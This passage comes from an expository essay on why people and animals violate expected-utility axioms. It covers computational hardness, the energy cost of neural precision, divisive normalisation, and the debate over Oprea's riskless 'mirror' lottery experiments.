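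The argument from the backpacker's problem is stronger, but it mainly concerns the difficulty of finding the best option. The backpacker can compare any two loads by adding up the values of their items, so his ranking is complete even if he fails to find the best load.

A choice between two options can also require solving a hard problem. Bossaerts and colleagues imagine bets that pay $1 if a particular item belongs in the best load. A chooser who satisfied Savage's axioms and fully understood the problem would know which bets would pay, but finding out may require solving the whole problem. A hummingbird choosing between two territories may do best in the one with the shorter route around its flowers. With 20 patches of flowers there are about 60 million billion possible round trips, and finding the shortest is another NP-hard problem. Camara excludes such cases by assuming that menus come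 with plain descriptions of their outcomes, which animals don't always have.

### Updating beliefs

Updating takes little work as long as the animal can keep different kinds of information separate. If one food out of 100 becomes less nutritious, an animal that stores utilities has to change one number, while an animal that stores a preference for every pair of foods may have to change 99. If a hawk appears near a patch, the animal can revise its estimate of the danger there without changing how much it values the seeds.

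Bossaerts and colleagues describe an easy case of learning about probabilities. Someone follows ten securities, each equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one gives a positive signal 70% of the time, and a worthless one does so 30% of the time. After one positive signal, the probability that a security is good rises from 50% to 70%, and after two it is about 84%. A negative signal cancels a positive one, so the person only has to remember one number for each security, the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones. After 21 positive signals and nine negative ones, that number is 12, and the person can be almost certain that the security is good.

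The ten securities have 1,024 possible combinations of good and worthless, but she can ignore these because the securities are independent. If they all depended on one another, she might need 1,023 probabilities to describe her beliefs, and more than a million with 20 securities. Every new signal could change all of these probabilities. Bossaerts and colleagues report that even approximating probabilities is NP-hard in general.

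A bird that tracks predators may face a small version of this problem. A hawk at one patch can't be at another, so news about one patch should change the bird's estimate of the danger at the others. A bird that treated the patches as independent would save effort, but its choices might not fit any single set of beliefs.

### Does worst-case difficulty matter?

A problem can be NP-hard even if most instances of it are easy to solve. An animal might therefore maximise expected utility in nearly every situation it meets, and come close in the rest. Defenders of expected-utility theory may also say that an animal only has to act as if it solved these problems.

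Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, replies with an example of a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year over the other 1%. A sensible person would stop after a minute and settle for something less than the best, which violates the axioms because they require maximising expected utility without exception. The reply succeeds as a defence of his theorems but is less helpful for explaining animal behaviour, because it predicts occasional mistakes in complicated situations, while experimenters have found regular violations in simple ones.

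Bossaerts and colleagues reject the "as if" defence, drawing on work by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues. If an animal's choices always match the solution to a hard problem, then something has solved the problem, whatever goes on inside the animal. Natural selection can find good designs without any animal having to think, but it works by trial and error. Suppose a jay has 60 storage sites, and winters follow the same complicated pattern for a million generations. If each of a billion jays tried a different plan in every generation, they would still have tried less than a thousandth of the possible plans. Selection can build on earlier successes, so it would do much better than blind search, but it could also settle on a plan that no small change improves.

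But selection may not have to solve the worst cases. Van Rooij and colleagues, among others, have studied how hard problems become easy when the situations are restricted. Suppose the jay's sites lie in a row, and the two places where food survives in any winter are always at neighbouring sites. The jay could then work along the row, keeping track of the best plan so far that ends with a high store and the best that ends with a low one. For 30 sites, it would compare 116 combinations instead of a billion plans and still find the best plan. It is largely unknown whether real problems are restricted like this. Bossaerts and colleagues say that little is known about the problems people typically face, but that many of the real problems researchers have studied are hard.

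An agent could also settle for an approximate answer. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that for some problems, even getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it. Finding the largest safe diet in the earlier example is one of these problems. But their main example is not, because computer scientists have known since the 1970s how to get within any chosen percentage of the best load in a reasonable time.

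Animals can also do well with simple rules. Robson describes an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two feeding places with unknown chances of reward. The best strategy balances collecting food now against learning which place is better, and is often extremely complicated. The birds came within 5% of the highest possible payoff.

A bird that already knows two feeders well doesn't need to search or update complicated beliefs. If its choices are inconsistent because consistency would take more resources, those resources must go into comparing the two values, perhaps because precise neural signals take more energy than rough ones.

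## Can the cost of neural precision produce inconsistent choices?

A bird that knows two feeders well still has to compare them using noisy neurons. A neuron signals mainly by firing brief electrical pulses, and the number it fires in response to the same thing varies from moment to moment. Averaging over more neurons reduces this noise, but each neuron needs energy. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that this trade-off explains why people and animals choose inconsistently. Beyond a certain point, extra precision would use more energy than better choices would bring in, so selection no longer favors it.

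### Where selection should stop

Suppose a bird chooses between feeders with 10 and 9 units of food. If it compares them with n neurons, the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 4/√n units. Each neuron uses 0.001 units of food per choice.

| Neurons | Chance of a mistake | Food lost to mistakes | Food used by neurons | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 0.309 | 0.004 | 0.313 |
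| 16 | 16% | 0.159 | 0.016 | 0.175 |
| 64 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| 144 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.144 | 0.145 |

The total is lowest at about 60 neurons, where the bird still makes mistakes in nearly 3% of its choices. A bird with 144 neurons would choose more consistently but be worse fed.

These mistakes are random, and on average the bird still prefers the better feeder. Glimcher distinguishes this random inconsistency from structured inconsistency, in which a change of context shifts preferences in a predictable direction. His thesis therefore holds only if precision uses enough energy to matter and the best way of saving that energy produces the structured violations that experimenters find.

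### How much energy precision takes

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its resting energy, or roughly 17 watts (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). Glimcher imagines a brain with ten times the precision and capacity, and assumes it would need ten times the energy. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, 400 of them for the brain, would then need 5,600.

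That calculation scales up the whole brain, including the parts that control breathing and movement. If comparing values took 1% of the brain's energy, increasing that part's energy use tenfold would add only 36 kilocalories a day, less than 2% of the energy in the person's food. But ten times as many neurons may not give ten times the precision. If the neurons' noise is independent, averaging over ten times as many reduces it by a factor of only about 3.2, and a tenfold reduction would take a hundred times as many neurons.

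Measurements on single cells give a better idea of how much energy neural signals use. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, so biologists measure a signal's energy use in ATP molecules. In the blowfly's retina, sending one bit of information across a chemical synapse, a junction between two neurons, takes about 10,000 ATP molecules. Coding a bit in spikes takes between one million and ten million. These figures are several orders of magnitude above the physical minimum. Glimcher appeals to thermodynamics to argue that more precision must always use more energy, but the amount an animal uses depends on how its cells work.

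The energy needed per bit also rises with a cell's capacity. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from light-sensitive cells in four species of fly. In bright light, the cells of a large flesh fly carried about 1,130 bits a second and those of a small fruit fly about 200. Energy use differed about 25-fold across the species, so each bit took roughly four times as much energy in the high-capacity cells. In the dark, when they had almost nothing to signal, the high-capacity cells still used about 20 times as much energy as the low-capacity ones.

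An animal spends energy on a precise cell even when it isn't using it, and each extra bit of information takes more energy than the last. Glimcher's argument requires such diminishing returns, but this evidence comes from cells that detect light, not cells that compare values.

### What underfed mice give up

The mouse brain can adjust its precision to the food supply. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of male mice until they weighed 15% less than normal. They then let the mice eat their fill before each recording, to separate long-term scarcity from immediate hunger. Neurons in the visual cortex used 29% less ATP on the currents that excite them but fired just as many spikes. They also became less selective, responding to a roughly 32% wider range of line angles.

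The change also affected behaviour. In a water maze, mice had to swim towards stripes at one angle and avoid stripes at another. Underfed mice did as well as the others when the angles differed by 10°, but significantly worse at 7.5°. At 5° the groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because the task had become too hard for both. When the team gave underfed mice leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, their neurons became selective again, so the loss of precision was not simply damage from poor nutrition.

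Underfed mice lost the finest distinctions first, as predicted for the bird in the table. But *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in female mice. Their energy use fell by 12% and their selectivity by 13%, compared with 24% and 27% in males, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Neither study tested choices between rewards. If the brain also saves energy by representing value less precisely, underfed male mice should choose less consistently between two nearly equal drops of water, even right after a full meal.

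The mice also saved energy without firing fewer spikes. Theorists often measure efficiency as information per spike, but Padamsey and colleagues cite estimates that excitatory currents at synapses use about 57% of the energy for electrical signalling in grey matter, and spikes 23%. The code that carries the most information per spike may therefore not use the least energy.

### Thinking harder uses little extra energy

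Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) puts the increase at about 1% of the whole body's energy use, which is small because neurons stay active even at rest. An animal would therefore probably save little energy by comparing its options less precisely.

This rules out the simple energy explanation, in which people and animals choose inconsistently to save energy on each decision. Glimcher's version is still possible because it concerns the energy needed to build and maintain a more precise brain. The same review suggests that selection acts more strongly on the brain's structure than on how readily animals use it.

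Even the small amount of energy used by effortful thought might matter when the benefit is tiny. Based on the human figures, an hour of effortful thought a day would use about 0.04% of the body's energy. That is slightly more than the 0.03% that the bird in the earlier example gained when it stopped confusing two nearly equal foods.

### Efficient coding

Glimcher uses efficient coding to explain structured inconsistency. Efficient coding means using a limited range of signals to carry as much useful information as possible. Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed it for the senses in the 1950s and 1960s. An efficient code uses most of its range for the things an animal meets most often.

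Suppose a neuron has ten distinguishable firing rates for rewards between 0 and 50 units, and 80% of the rewards an animal encounters lie between 10 and 20. If the rates are evenly spaced, each covers 5 units, so the animal can't tell a reward of 11 from one of 14. An efficient neuron would use eight rates for rewards between 10 and 20, one for smaller rewards and one for larger ones. The animal could then tell 11 from 14, but not 25 from 45.

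Distorting the scale in this way can make an animal cautious, but caution doesn't violate the expected-utility axioms as long as the scale stays fixed. Suppose the efficient scale scores no reward as 0, a reward of 15 as 0.5 and a reward of 50 as 1. An animal that averaged these scores would be indifferent between a sure 15 and an even chance of 50 or nothing, although the gamble yields 25 on average.

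Choices become inconsistent when the scale adapts. If the animal moves to a place where most rewards lie between 40 and 50, an efficient neuron will use most of its range for those rewards. The score for 15 might fall to 0.075, while 50 still scores 1. The animal will now strongly prefer the gamble, although neither option has changed.

Glimcher describes an experiment that found a related effect in people. Hungry participants bid for 30 snacks, then bid repeatedly for only the ten they valued least or the ten they valued most. When they bid on all 30 again, participants who had adapted to the low-valued snacks bid about 10% more than they had at first, and those who had adapted to the high-valued ones bid less. The shift faded over the next few dozen trials.

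*Do humans make good decisions?* (2015) reports that when conditions keep changing, people's perceptual judgements depend on context in the same way as their economic choices. In *Resource-rational decision making*, Bhui, Lai and Gershman also use limits on information to explain why people judge outcomes against a reference point and why their choices vary.

### Divisive normalisation

A brain can also adjust its scale to the options currently on offer. In divisive normalisation, it divides the signal for each option by a term that grows with the total value of the menu. A simple version is

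R_i = R_max × v_i / (M + v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n),

where R_i is the firing rate for option i, v_i is the option's value, R_max is the highest possible rate, and M is a constant that reflects the values the animal usually meets. Glimcher's version also gives each option a weight in the sum and raises the values to a power. A small circuit could do the division approximately, with inhibitory neurons adding up the activity of the value neurons and damping it.

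Normalisation helps an animal use the same neurons for small and large values. Suppose M is 5 and the highest rate is 100 spikes a second. Options worth 10 and 8 produce rates of 43 and 35, and options worth 100 and 80 produce rates of 54 and 43, so the animal can tell the options in each pair apart. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100, the first pair would produce rates of only 10 and 8.

The drawback is that each option affects the signals for the others. With only the options worth 10 and 8 on the menu, their signals differ by 2/23 of the highest rate, or 8.7%. If a third option worth 6 joins them, the difference shrinks to 2/29, or 6.9%. The noise stays the same, so the animal makes more mistakes. Suppose each signal has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the highest rate:

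| Menu | Takes the 10 | Takes the 8 | Takes the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 89% | 11% | – |
| 10, 8 and 6 | 82% | 16% | 2% |

Adding the third option raises the second-best option's share of choices from 11% to 16%, which violates regularity, even though the animal almost never chooses the third. The best option is even harder to pick out on a large menu. With one option worth 10 and nine worth 8, the best option's signal exceeds each of the others by only 2/87, or about 0.023. Glimcher reports that normalisation predicts people's errors on large menus better than models in which the noise doesn't depend on the menu.

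### What a shared divisor cannot explain

Dividing every value by the same number can't change their order, so the average signal for the option worth 10 stays above that for the option worth 8, whatever other options are available. A shared divisor therefore can't explain why most worms switched from isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl when a third odour appeared. One odour weakened the worms' response to another but not the reverse, so the two odours didn't share a divisor.

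Cycles are impossible for the same reason. Normalisation can't even account for the grey jays' failure of strong stochastic transitivity, because when three options appear in pairs, the preference for the best over the worst is always the strongest. If the options are worth 10, 8 and 6, for example, the signals differ by 8.7% for the top two, 10.5% for the bottom two and 19% for the best and worst.

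In addition, a larger shared divisor should have weakened the hummingbirds' preference for the large flower, but the decoy strengthened it.

Normalisation does not explain the common-ratio effect either. Noise can produce a similar pattern when the scaled-down options are closer in value, but normalisation removes even that. If the brain divided each expected utility by the total, with M at zero, the signals would differ by the same amount in both pairs, so the chooser would make mistakes equally often in each. A larger M would restore only part of the pattern. Glimcher says that researchers have made little progress in understanding how the brain represents probabilities.

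### Deriving normalisation from the cost of information

In 2019, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher showed that divisive normalisation can be the best response to the cost of information. Suppose a chooser can set p_i, the probability of taking each option, but predictable choices cost more than random ones. It should maximise

Σ p_i v_i − k(ln n − H), where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

The first term is the average value of what the chooser gets. The entropy H measures how random the choices are. With n options, H is highest when the chooser picks each with equal probability, and the penalty for predictability is then zero. The parameter k sets how heavily predictable choices are penalized.

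The best probability of choosing option i is proportional to exp(v_i/k), where v_i is the option's value. If k is 2, the chooser should take the option worth 10 over the option worth 8 in 73% of choices. If predictability requires fewer resources, so that k falls to 1, the figure rises to 88%.

If k is the same for every menu, a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Divisive normalisation requires k to grow with the total value on offer. For example, k could be one-tenth of the sum of that total and M, with M again at 5. When only the options worth 10 and 8 are on offer, the option worth 10 is then chosen 70% of the time. When the option worth 6 is added, the option worth 10 accounts for 67% of the choices that go to either of the first two.

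Glimcher presents this result as showing that normalisation is optimally efficient. That is true if the cost of predictability rises with the value of the menu, but this assumption produces the entire context effect. The derivation also measures this cost in information, not energy. Connecting the two would take measurements like those made in flies' eyes, but for the neurons that compare values.

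### The dispute over the third option

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported in 2013 that monkeys and people chose less reliably between two options as a third became more valuable, much as normalisation predicts. Glimcher also reports that neurons in the monkey parietal cortex fire in a pattern that fits the normalisation formula. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Neuroscience Behind Bad Decisions* (2016), Glimcher had so far shown that his theory worked under specific conditions, such as those of a candy-bar experiment.

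Sebastian Gluth and colleagues later failed to replicate the effect in people. They proposed that a valuable third option influences decisions by attracting attention. Glimcher, who co-wrote the original study, replies that a reanalysis of their data found the effect in most participants, though somewhat more weakly than expected. He also mentions another study with similar but not fully consistent results, and he acknowledges that this prediction is more controversial than the others.

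The effect would be hard to detect even if the model were right. In the worked example, raising the third option's value from 2 to 6 increases the chance that the signal for the 8 exceeds the signal for the 10 from about 13% to 16%. One person would have to make nearly 800 choices at each of the third option's two values for the difference to be twice its standard error. Pooling data from many people helps, but not if the third option affects them in different ways. A failed replication is therefore strong evidence that the effect isn't large, but only weak evidence that it is absent.

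### Normalising each attribute separately

Glimcher accepts that the basic model can't produce clear reversals of preference. He says that versions with two successive stages, or versions that encode each attribute separately, can do so. The second kind can also produce a cycle. Suppose a bird scores three flowers on three attributes:

| Flower | Sweetness | Volume | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
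| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The bird divides each score by 1 plus the total for that attribute, then adds up the results. When it compares A and B, A gets 1/4 + 2/7 + 4/6 = 1.20 and B gets 2/4 + 4/7 + 1/6 = 1.24, so it prefers B, because dividing makes A's one large advantage count for less than B's two smaller ones. By the same calculation, the bird prefers C to B and A to C.

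A decoy can reverse a preference in a similar way. Suppose site X scores 10 for food and 4 for safety, and site Y scores 5 and 8. Under the same rule, X beats Y by 0.933 to 0.928. A decoy that scores 8 for food and 1 for safety is worse than X in both respects, but adding it makes Y win by 0.780 to 0.702. The decoy raises the total for food much more than the total for safety, so X's advantage in food counts for less.

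This flexibility makes the model harder to test. Without the constant, its prediction for the hummingbirds depends on how much each attribute of the flowers matters to them. If volume and sweetness count equally, the decoy reduces the large flower's lead over the small, sweet one from 0.36 to 0.33. If sweetness counts double, the decoy increases the lead from 0.21 to 0.24. The birds' preference did grow stronger, but that supports the model only if a separate experiment shows that sweetness matters that much more to them.

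The derivation from information costs concerns a divisor that all the options share, so it doesn't show that dividing each attribute separately is efficient. Glimcher leaves the plausibility of these extensions to future work.

### Ignoring the momentary loser

In other models, some noise is unavoidable and the agent chooses as well as it can despite it. These models support the resource explanation for inconsistent choices only if the noise persists because removing it would take too many resources.

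Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues found that when people accumulate evidence about several options over time, they partly discard information about whichever option looks worse at a given moment, a policy called selective integration. This can produce cycles among equally good options. Suppose the three columns of the flower table show how good each flower looks at three successive moments. Each flower's scores add up to 7. But if the bird entirely ignores whichever flower looks worse at each moment, B beats A by 6 to 4, because B looks better at the first two moments and A only at the last. In the same way, C beats B and A beats C.

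The policy is useful because it exaggerates differences between options before more noise is added. Suppose one option scores 5, 6 and 4 at the three moments and another scores 4, 3 and 5. The totals are 15 and 12, a difference of 3. If the chooser ignores the lower score at each moment, the totals are 11 and 5, a difference of 6. If the final comparison then adds noise with a standard deviation of 4, this larger difference reduces the chance of picking the worse option from 23% to 7%.

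Selective integration can also mislead, because it favours an option that wins often by a little over one that wins rarely by a lot, so it is worth using only when late noise is large enough. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied on it more. They also found the predicted cycles, with significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity when three equally valuable options differed in how often each beat the others. Because the options were equally valuable, the cycles did not make people worse off.

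### When a decoy carries information

Andrew Howes and colleagues showed that noise can also make it sensible to respond to a decoy. In their model, a person can calculate a gamble's expected value only roughly, but also notices, with some errors, which gamble has the bigger prize or the better chance of winning. The person chooses best by using both the rough calculation and these comparisons.

In an extreme case, the person knows only how the options rank by prize and by probability. Suppose prizes and probabilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Gamble A has the bigger prize and gamble B the better chance of winning. With only two gambles, the larger number averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so each gamble is worth 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 on average.

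We now add a decoy that has a smaller prize and a lower chance of winning than A, but a bigger prize than B. A's prize is the largest of the three and B's is the smallest, so we should expect them to be 3/4 and 1/4. B's chance of winning is the largest and A's is in the middle, so we should expect those to be 3/4 and 1/2. A is then worth 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and B is worth 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The person should choose A, although nothing about A or B has changed.

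This resembles Natenzon's explanation of the túngara frogs, and it predicts the usual human response to such a decoy. It also implies that the effect should shrink as people calculate expected values more precisely, and that someone who could calculate them exactly would not need the decoy.

### Distorted probabilities as a correction

Juechems and colleagues applied similar reasoning to how people perceive amounts and probabilities. They calculated which distortions would earn the most for a chooser whose decisions always contain some noise, and found that these resembled people's actual distortions. In two experiments, they changed the conditions that determine the best distortion, and people adjusted accordingly.

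Herold and Netzer instead explain distorted probabilities as compensation for distorted values. Suppose a person's values rise with the square root of a gain and fall with the square root of a loss, so large amounts count for too little compared with small ones. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $9 gains $1.90 on average, but this person values it at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7 and turns it down.

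If the person treats the 10% as 25% and the 90% as 75%, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.25, so the person accepts it. The same weights prevent the opposite mistake. A gamble with a 90% chance of winning $9 and a 10% chance of losing $100 loses money on average. The person would accept it without the weights but refuses it with them.

Like the inverse-S curve described earlier, weights of this kind can produce the common-ratio effect. On Herold and Netzer's account, limited precision could therefore lead to violations of the independence axiom, if efficient coding is what distorts the values. The account also implies that a chooser with undistorted values shouldn't distort probabilities. The Cambridge monkey with the most reversals doesn't fit this prediction, because its choices implied strongly distorted probabilities but almost undistorted values.

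## Do experiments show that complexity causes the violations?

If limited precision or the effort of calculation makes people break the expected-utility axioms, violations should become more common as options become harder to compare. They should persist when an experimenter removes the risk but keeps the difficulty. They should shrink when people get help or have more money at stake. Economists have tested all three predictions, almost always on people.

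### Harder comparisons

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measures how hard two options are to compare by dividing the difference in their overall value by the sum of their differences on each attribute. If two phone plans are identical except that one has a $6 lower monthly fee, the ratio is 6/6 = 1, and the choice is easy. If that plan instead has a $20 lower fee but costs $14 more for data, it is still $6 better overall, but the ratio falls to 6/34 ≈ 0.18.

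People chose inconsistently about 5% of the time when one option was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. For choices between lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for the difference in value, so it doesn't arise only because the options in hard comparisons tend to be close in value. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, found a similar pattern when people chose between a sure payment and a gamble, facing each problem five times in a row. The more a gamble's outcomes varied, the more inconsistently people chose (a correlation of 0.53 across 948 problems).

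These studies show that difficulty makes choices noisier, but a noisy chooser may still obey every axiom on average. To explain a systematic violation such as the common-ratio effect, difficulty must also push choices in a particular direction.

A dislike of complicated lotteries could cause such violations. *Complexity Aversion* (2024) reports that in early experiments, expected utility explained people's choices well when both lotteries had the same number of outcomes, but most choices violated the theory when the numbers differed. Suppose someone values money at face value but deducts $300 from any lottery with two possible outcomes. She values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $3,200 − $300 = $2,900, so she takes a sure $3,000 instead. If we divide the chances by four, both options have two outcomes. She values the 25% chance of $3,000 at $750 − $300 = $450 and the 20% chance of $4,000 at $800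 − $300 = $500, so she now chooses the chance of $4,000.

A penalty for extra outcomes can't explain the Cambridge monkeys' choices, however. Their common-consequence test first offered a choice between a sure reward and a gamble with three outcomes, then a choice between two options with two outcomes each. The penalty should have made the monkeys more cautious in the first choice, but most of their shifts went the other way.

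Researchers also disagree about what makes a lottery complex. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) measures how far a single lottery is from a sure outcome, while an earlier measure by Enke and Shubatt depends mainly on how much two lotteries differ from each other. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is far from a sure outcome, so it may be hard to price. But it is easy to see that a bet on the same flip is better if it pays $1 more whichever side comes up.

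### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, removed the risk from lotteries and tried to keep everything else the same. Participants saw each lottery as 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 each and ten held nothing, and it paid the contents of one box chosen at random. Its riskless "mirror" showed the same boxes but paid their total divided by 100, which is $22.50. A cautious person might sensibly value the lottery at $18, but valuing the mirror at $18 is a mistake.

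In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. For most of these lotteries and mirrors, participants chose between the boxes and each of a list of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switched gave their valuation. They valued the lotteries as if they gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which is the inverse-S weighting that can produce the common-ratio effect.

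They valued the mirrors in almost the same way, although the mirrors involve no probabilities. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong as in the lotteries, and the median difference between a person's two valuations was zero in every task. People who showed the pattern more strongly in mirrors also showed it more strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value.

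### Confusion or complexity?

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* that the match arose because the experiment confused participants. They found that 75% of participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of each mirror was close to its true value, while valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

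On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave answers such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Sohn (2025) reports in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* that 55% valued 90 boxes of $25 below ten boxes of $25. The two percentages differ so much that they probably come from different tests or samples, but both suggest that many participants were confused or careless.

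Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose valuations must lie between $0 and $25, and 30% of participants answer at random while the rest value every mirror exactly. The random answers average $12.50, so the mean valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 is

0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50.

By the same calculation, the mean valuation of a mirror worth $22.50 is $19.50. Judging from the means, people seem to treat 10% as 22% and 90% as 78%, although nobody does. The median valuations stay at $2.50 and $22.50.

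Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the median doesn't show the pattern. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of the mirrors departed from their true values in the usual direction. About 75% of all departures were in that direction. But random answers would depart in that direction at least as often in the example, since 90% of them would be above $2.50 and 75% would be above $6.25, the value of a mirror with 25 full boxes.

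Oprea's reply is more convincing about the comprehension questions, which he wrote to teach participants the rules rather than to test them. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Only 12% of all errors were both on the last question and of the kind that someone who mistook a mirror for a lottery would make. People who made more errors showed a stronger pattern in the lotteries as well as the mirrors. Careless answering would affect how people value lotteries, but mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not.

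The correlation between lotteries and mirrors, which Oprea considers his key evidence, was about as strong among participants with no errors. But carelessness could also produce this correlation, since a person who is careless with lotteries is probably careless with mirrors too. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) announced a revised comment that attributes the correlation to noisy answers. Some carelessness remained even in the error-free group, where 12.4% of participants gave incoherent valuations.

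Oprea and Simonsohn disagree partly about what to call a hasty answer. Oprea considers it a response to the effort of valuing a lottery, while Simonsohn considers it measurement error. But most of the people who understood the task best still showed the usual pattern of probability weighting. If haste were the whole explanation, they should have valued lotteries at close to their average payout, or at least shown no sign of weighting probabilities.

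Some experiments instead use simple choices between two options, which avoids the price list that may itself have confused people, but their results conflict. Oprea reports that Vieider found nearly identical choices over lotteries and mirrors, while Simonsohn reports that Wu found large differences.

### A common-ratio test without risk

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues built a riskless version of the common-ratio test in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026). In one of the risky problems, people chose between a sure $25 and an 80% chance of $30. In another, they chose between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. The riskless versions multiplied the dollar amounts by the chances, so people chose between $25 and 0.8 × $30, or between 0.2 × $25 and 0.2 × 0.8 × $30. They saw only the formulas and had to work out that $25 is more than $24 and $5 is more than $4.80.

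The main experiment had 999 participants. Those who simply made their choices behaved much like Oprea's participants. With risk, they chose the safe option 17 percentage points more often in the original pairs than in the scaled-down ones. Without risk, they chose the safe option's counterpart 14 points more often in the original pairs, and they chose the smaller sum 24% of the time.

Other participants first filled in a table showing the chances and payments for each option. The effect in risky choices was still 15 points, but the corresponding effect in riskless choices was much weaker, and wrong choices fell to 11%. This comparison is not entirely fair, because filling in the table also completed the arithmetic for the riskless problems. Someone who has written down $25 and $24 only has to pick the larger number, but someone who has written down an 80% chance of $30 must still decide what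 it is worth to her.

A follow-up with 300 people provides better evidence. Each riskless problem carried a prominent reminder that it involved no risk, but participants still had to do the calculation themselves. Bernheim and colleagues report that, with these reminders, riskless choices showed much less of the pattern, while the common-ratio effect remained strong in risky choices. They conclude that most of the similarity between risky and riskless choices arose because people mistook riskless problems for gambles.

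Doubts about arithmetic may explain some of the rest. In the original riskless pairs, a person who distrusts her sums can choose the option that requires no calculation, but in the scaled-down pairs both options require one. When participants filled in the table correctly but still chose the smaller sum, they took the safe option's counterpart 68% of the time in the original pairs and 57% in the scaled-down ones. Uncertainty about a calculation can therefore create something like a common-ratio effect, but choices of the smaller sum after a correct table made up only 2.7% of the riskless choices by people who filled in tables first.

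Arithmetic mistakes therefore probably don't fully explain the common-ratio effect. The effect could still arise because people find it hard to work out how much they dislike a risk, and riskless problems can't reproduce that difficulty.

### Help, practice and higher stakes

Oprea tried to make the valuations easier by showing four boxes instead of 100 and using sums of $20 instead of $25 in some tasks, but this made little difference. He suggests that people are avoiding the effort of setting up the problem rather than the arithmetic. When he used students and gave them more training and five times the stakes, the pattern became weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. A resource explanation predicts this, but the participants, the training and the stakes all changed at once.

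The stakes in the main experiment were also very low. Suppose a participant values a $2.50 mirror at $5.50. She will wrongly turn down sure payments of $3, $4 and $5, which are worth $4.50 more in total than taking the mirror three times. But only one participant in five received a bonus, and it depended on one row from one of 28 lists. If each list had 26 rows, her mistake would reduce her expected earnings by about an eighth of a cent, which participants earned in a third of a second. She would come out ahead by answering hastily if it saved her even one second. At five times the stakes and the same hourly earnings, she would come out ahead if it saved her two seconds. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people choose when a mistake would lose them a lot of money.

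People seem to violate the axioms less with practice. Oprea cites evidence that Allais-type violations decline with experience, and *Complexity Aversion* reports that people's dislike of complicated lotteries weakens over the rounds of an experiment. But the Cambridge monkeys violated the independence axiom even after long training.

Understanding the options doesn't remove the common-ratio effect. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiment, the effect was 15 points when participants had filled in the tables for a risky problem correctly and 8 points when they had made an error. If people broke the axiom because they misread the lotteries, we would expect the effect to be larger when they had made an error.

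In 2022, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices violated an axiom they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to do so. Oprea counts this as direct evidence that people prefer the axioms but fail to follow them because lotteries are complex.

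The revisions suggest that some violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. But people may break a rule because they never thought of it, rather than because applying it takes too much effort. They may also revise their choices to look consistent. The test can't be repeated with rats, because they can't endorse an axiom or be shown that they have broken one.

### Unsure what a gamble is worth

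Enke and Graeber study cognitive uncertainty, a person's uncertainty about which decision is best given her own preferences. After each choice, they ask how certain she is that it was her best decision. People who are less certain tend to respond less to changes in the problem, such as different odds.

To see how this differs from carelessness, suppose that nobody in the earlier example answers at random, but everyone moves each valuation 30% of the way towards $12.50. The mirrors worth $2.50 and $22.50 again receive average valuations of $5.50 and $19.50, but now the medians move too, because everyone makes the same error.

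That error may be a sensible response to noise. Suppose the true values in an experiment average $12.50, with a standard deviation of $7, and a person's rough calculations miss by a standard deviation of about $4.60. The most accurate estimate gives her calculation a weight of

7² / (7² + 4.6²) ≈ 0.7

and gives the average the remaining 0.3. Moving 30% of the way towards $12.50 is then exactly right, and it reduces her average squared error from about 21 to 15.

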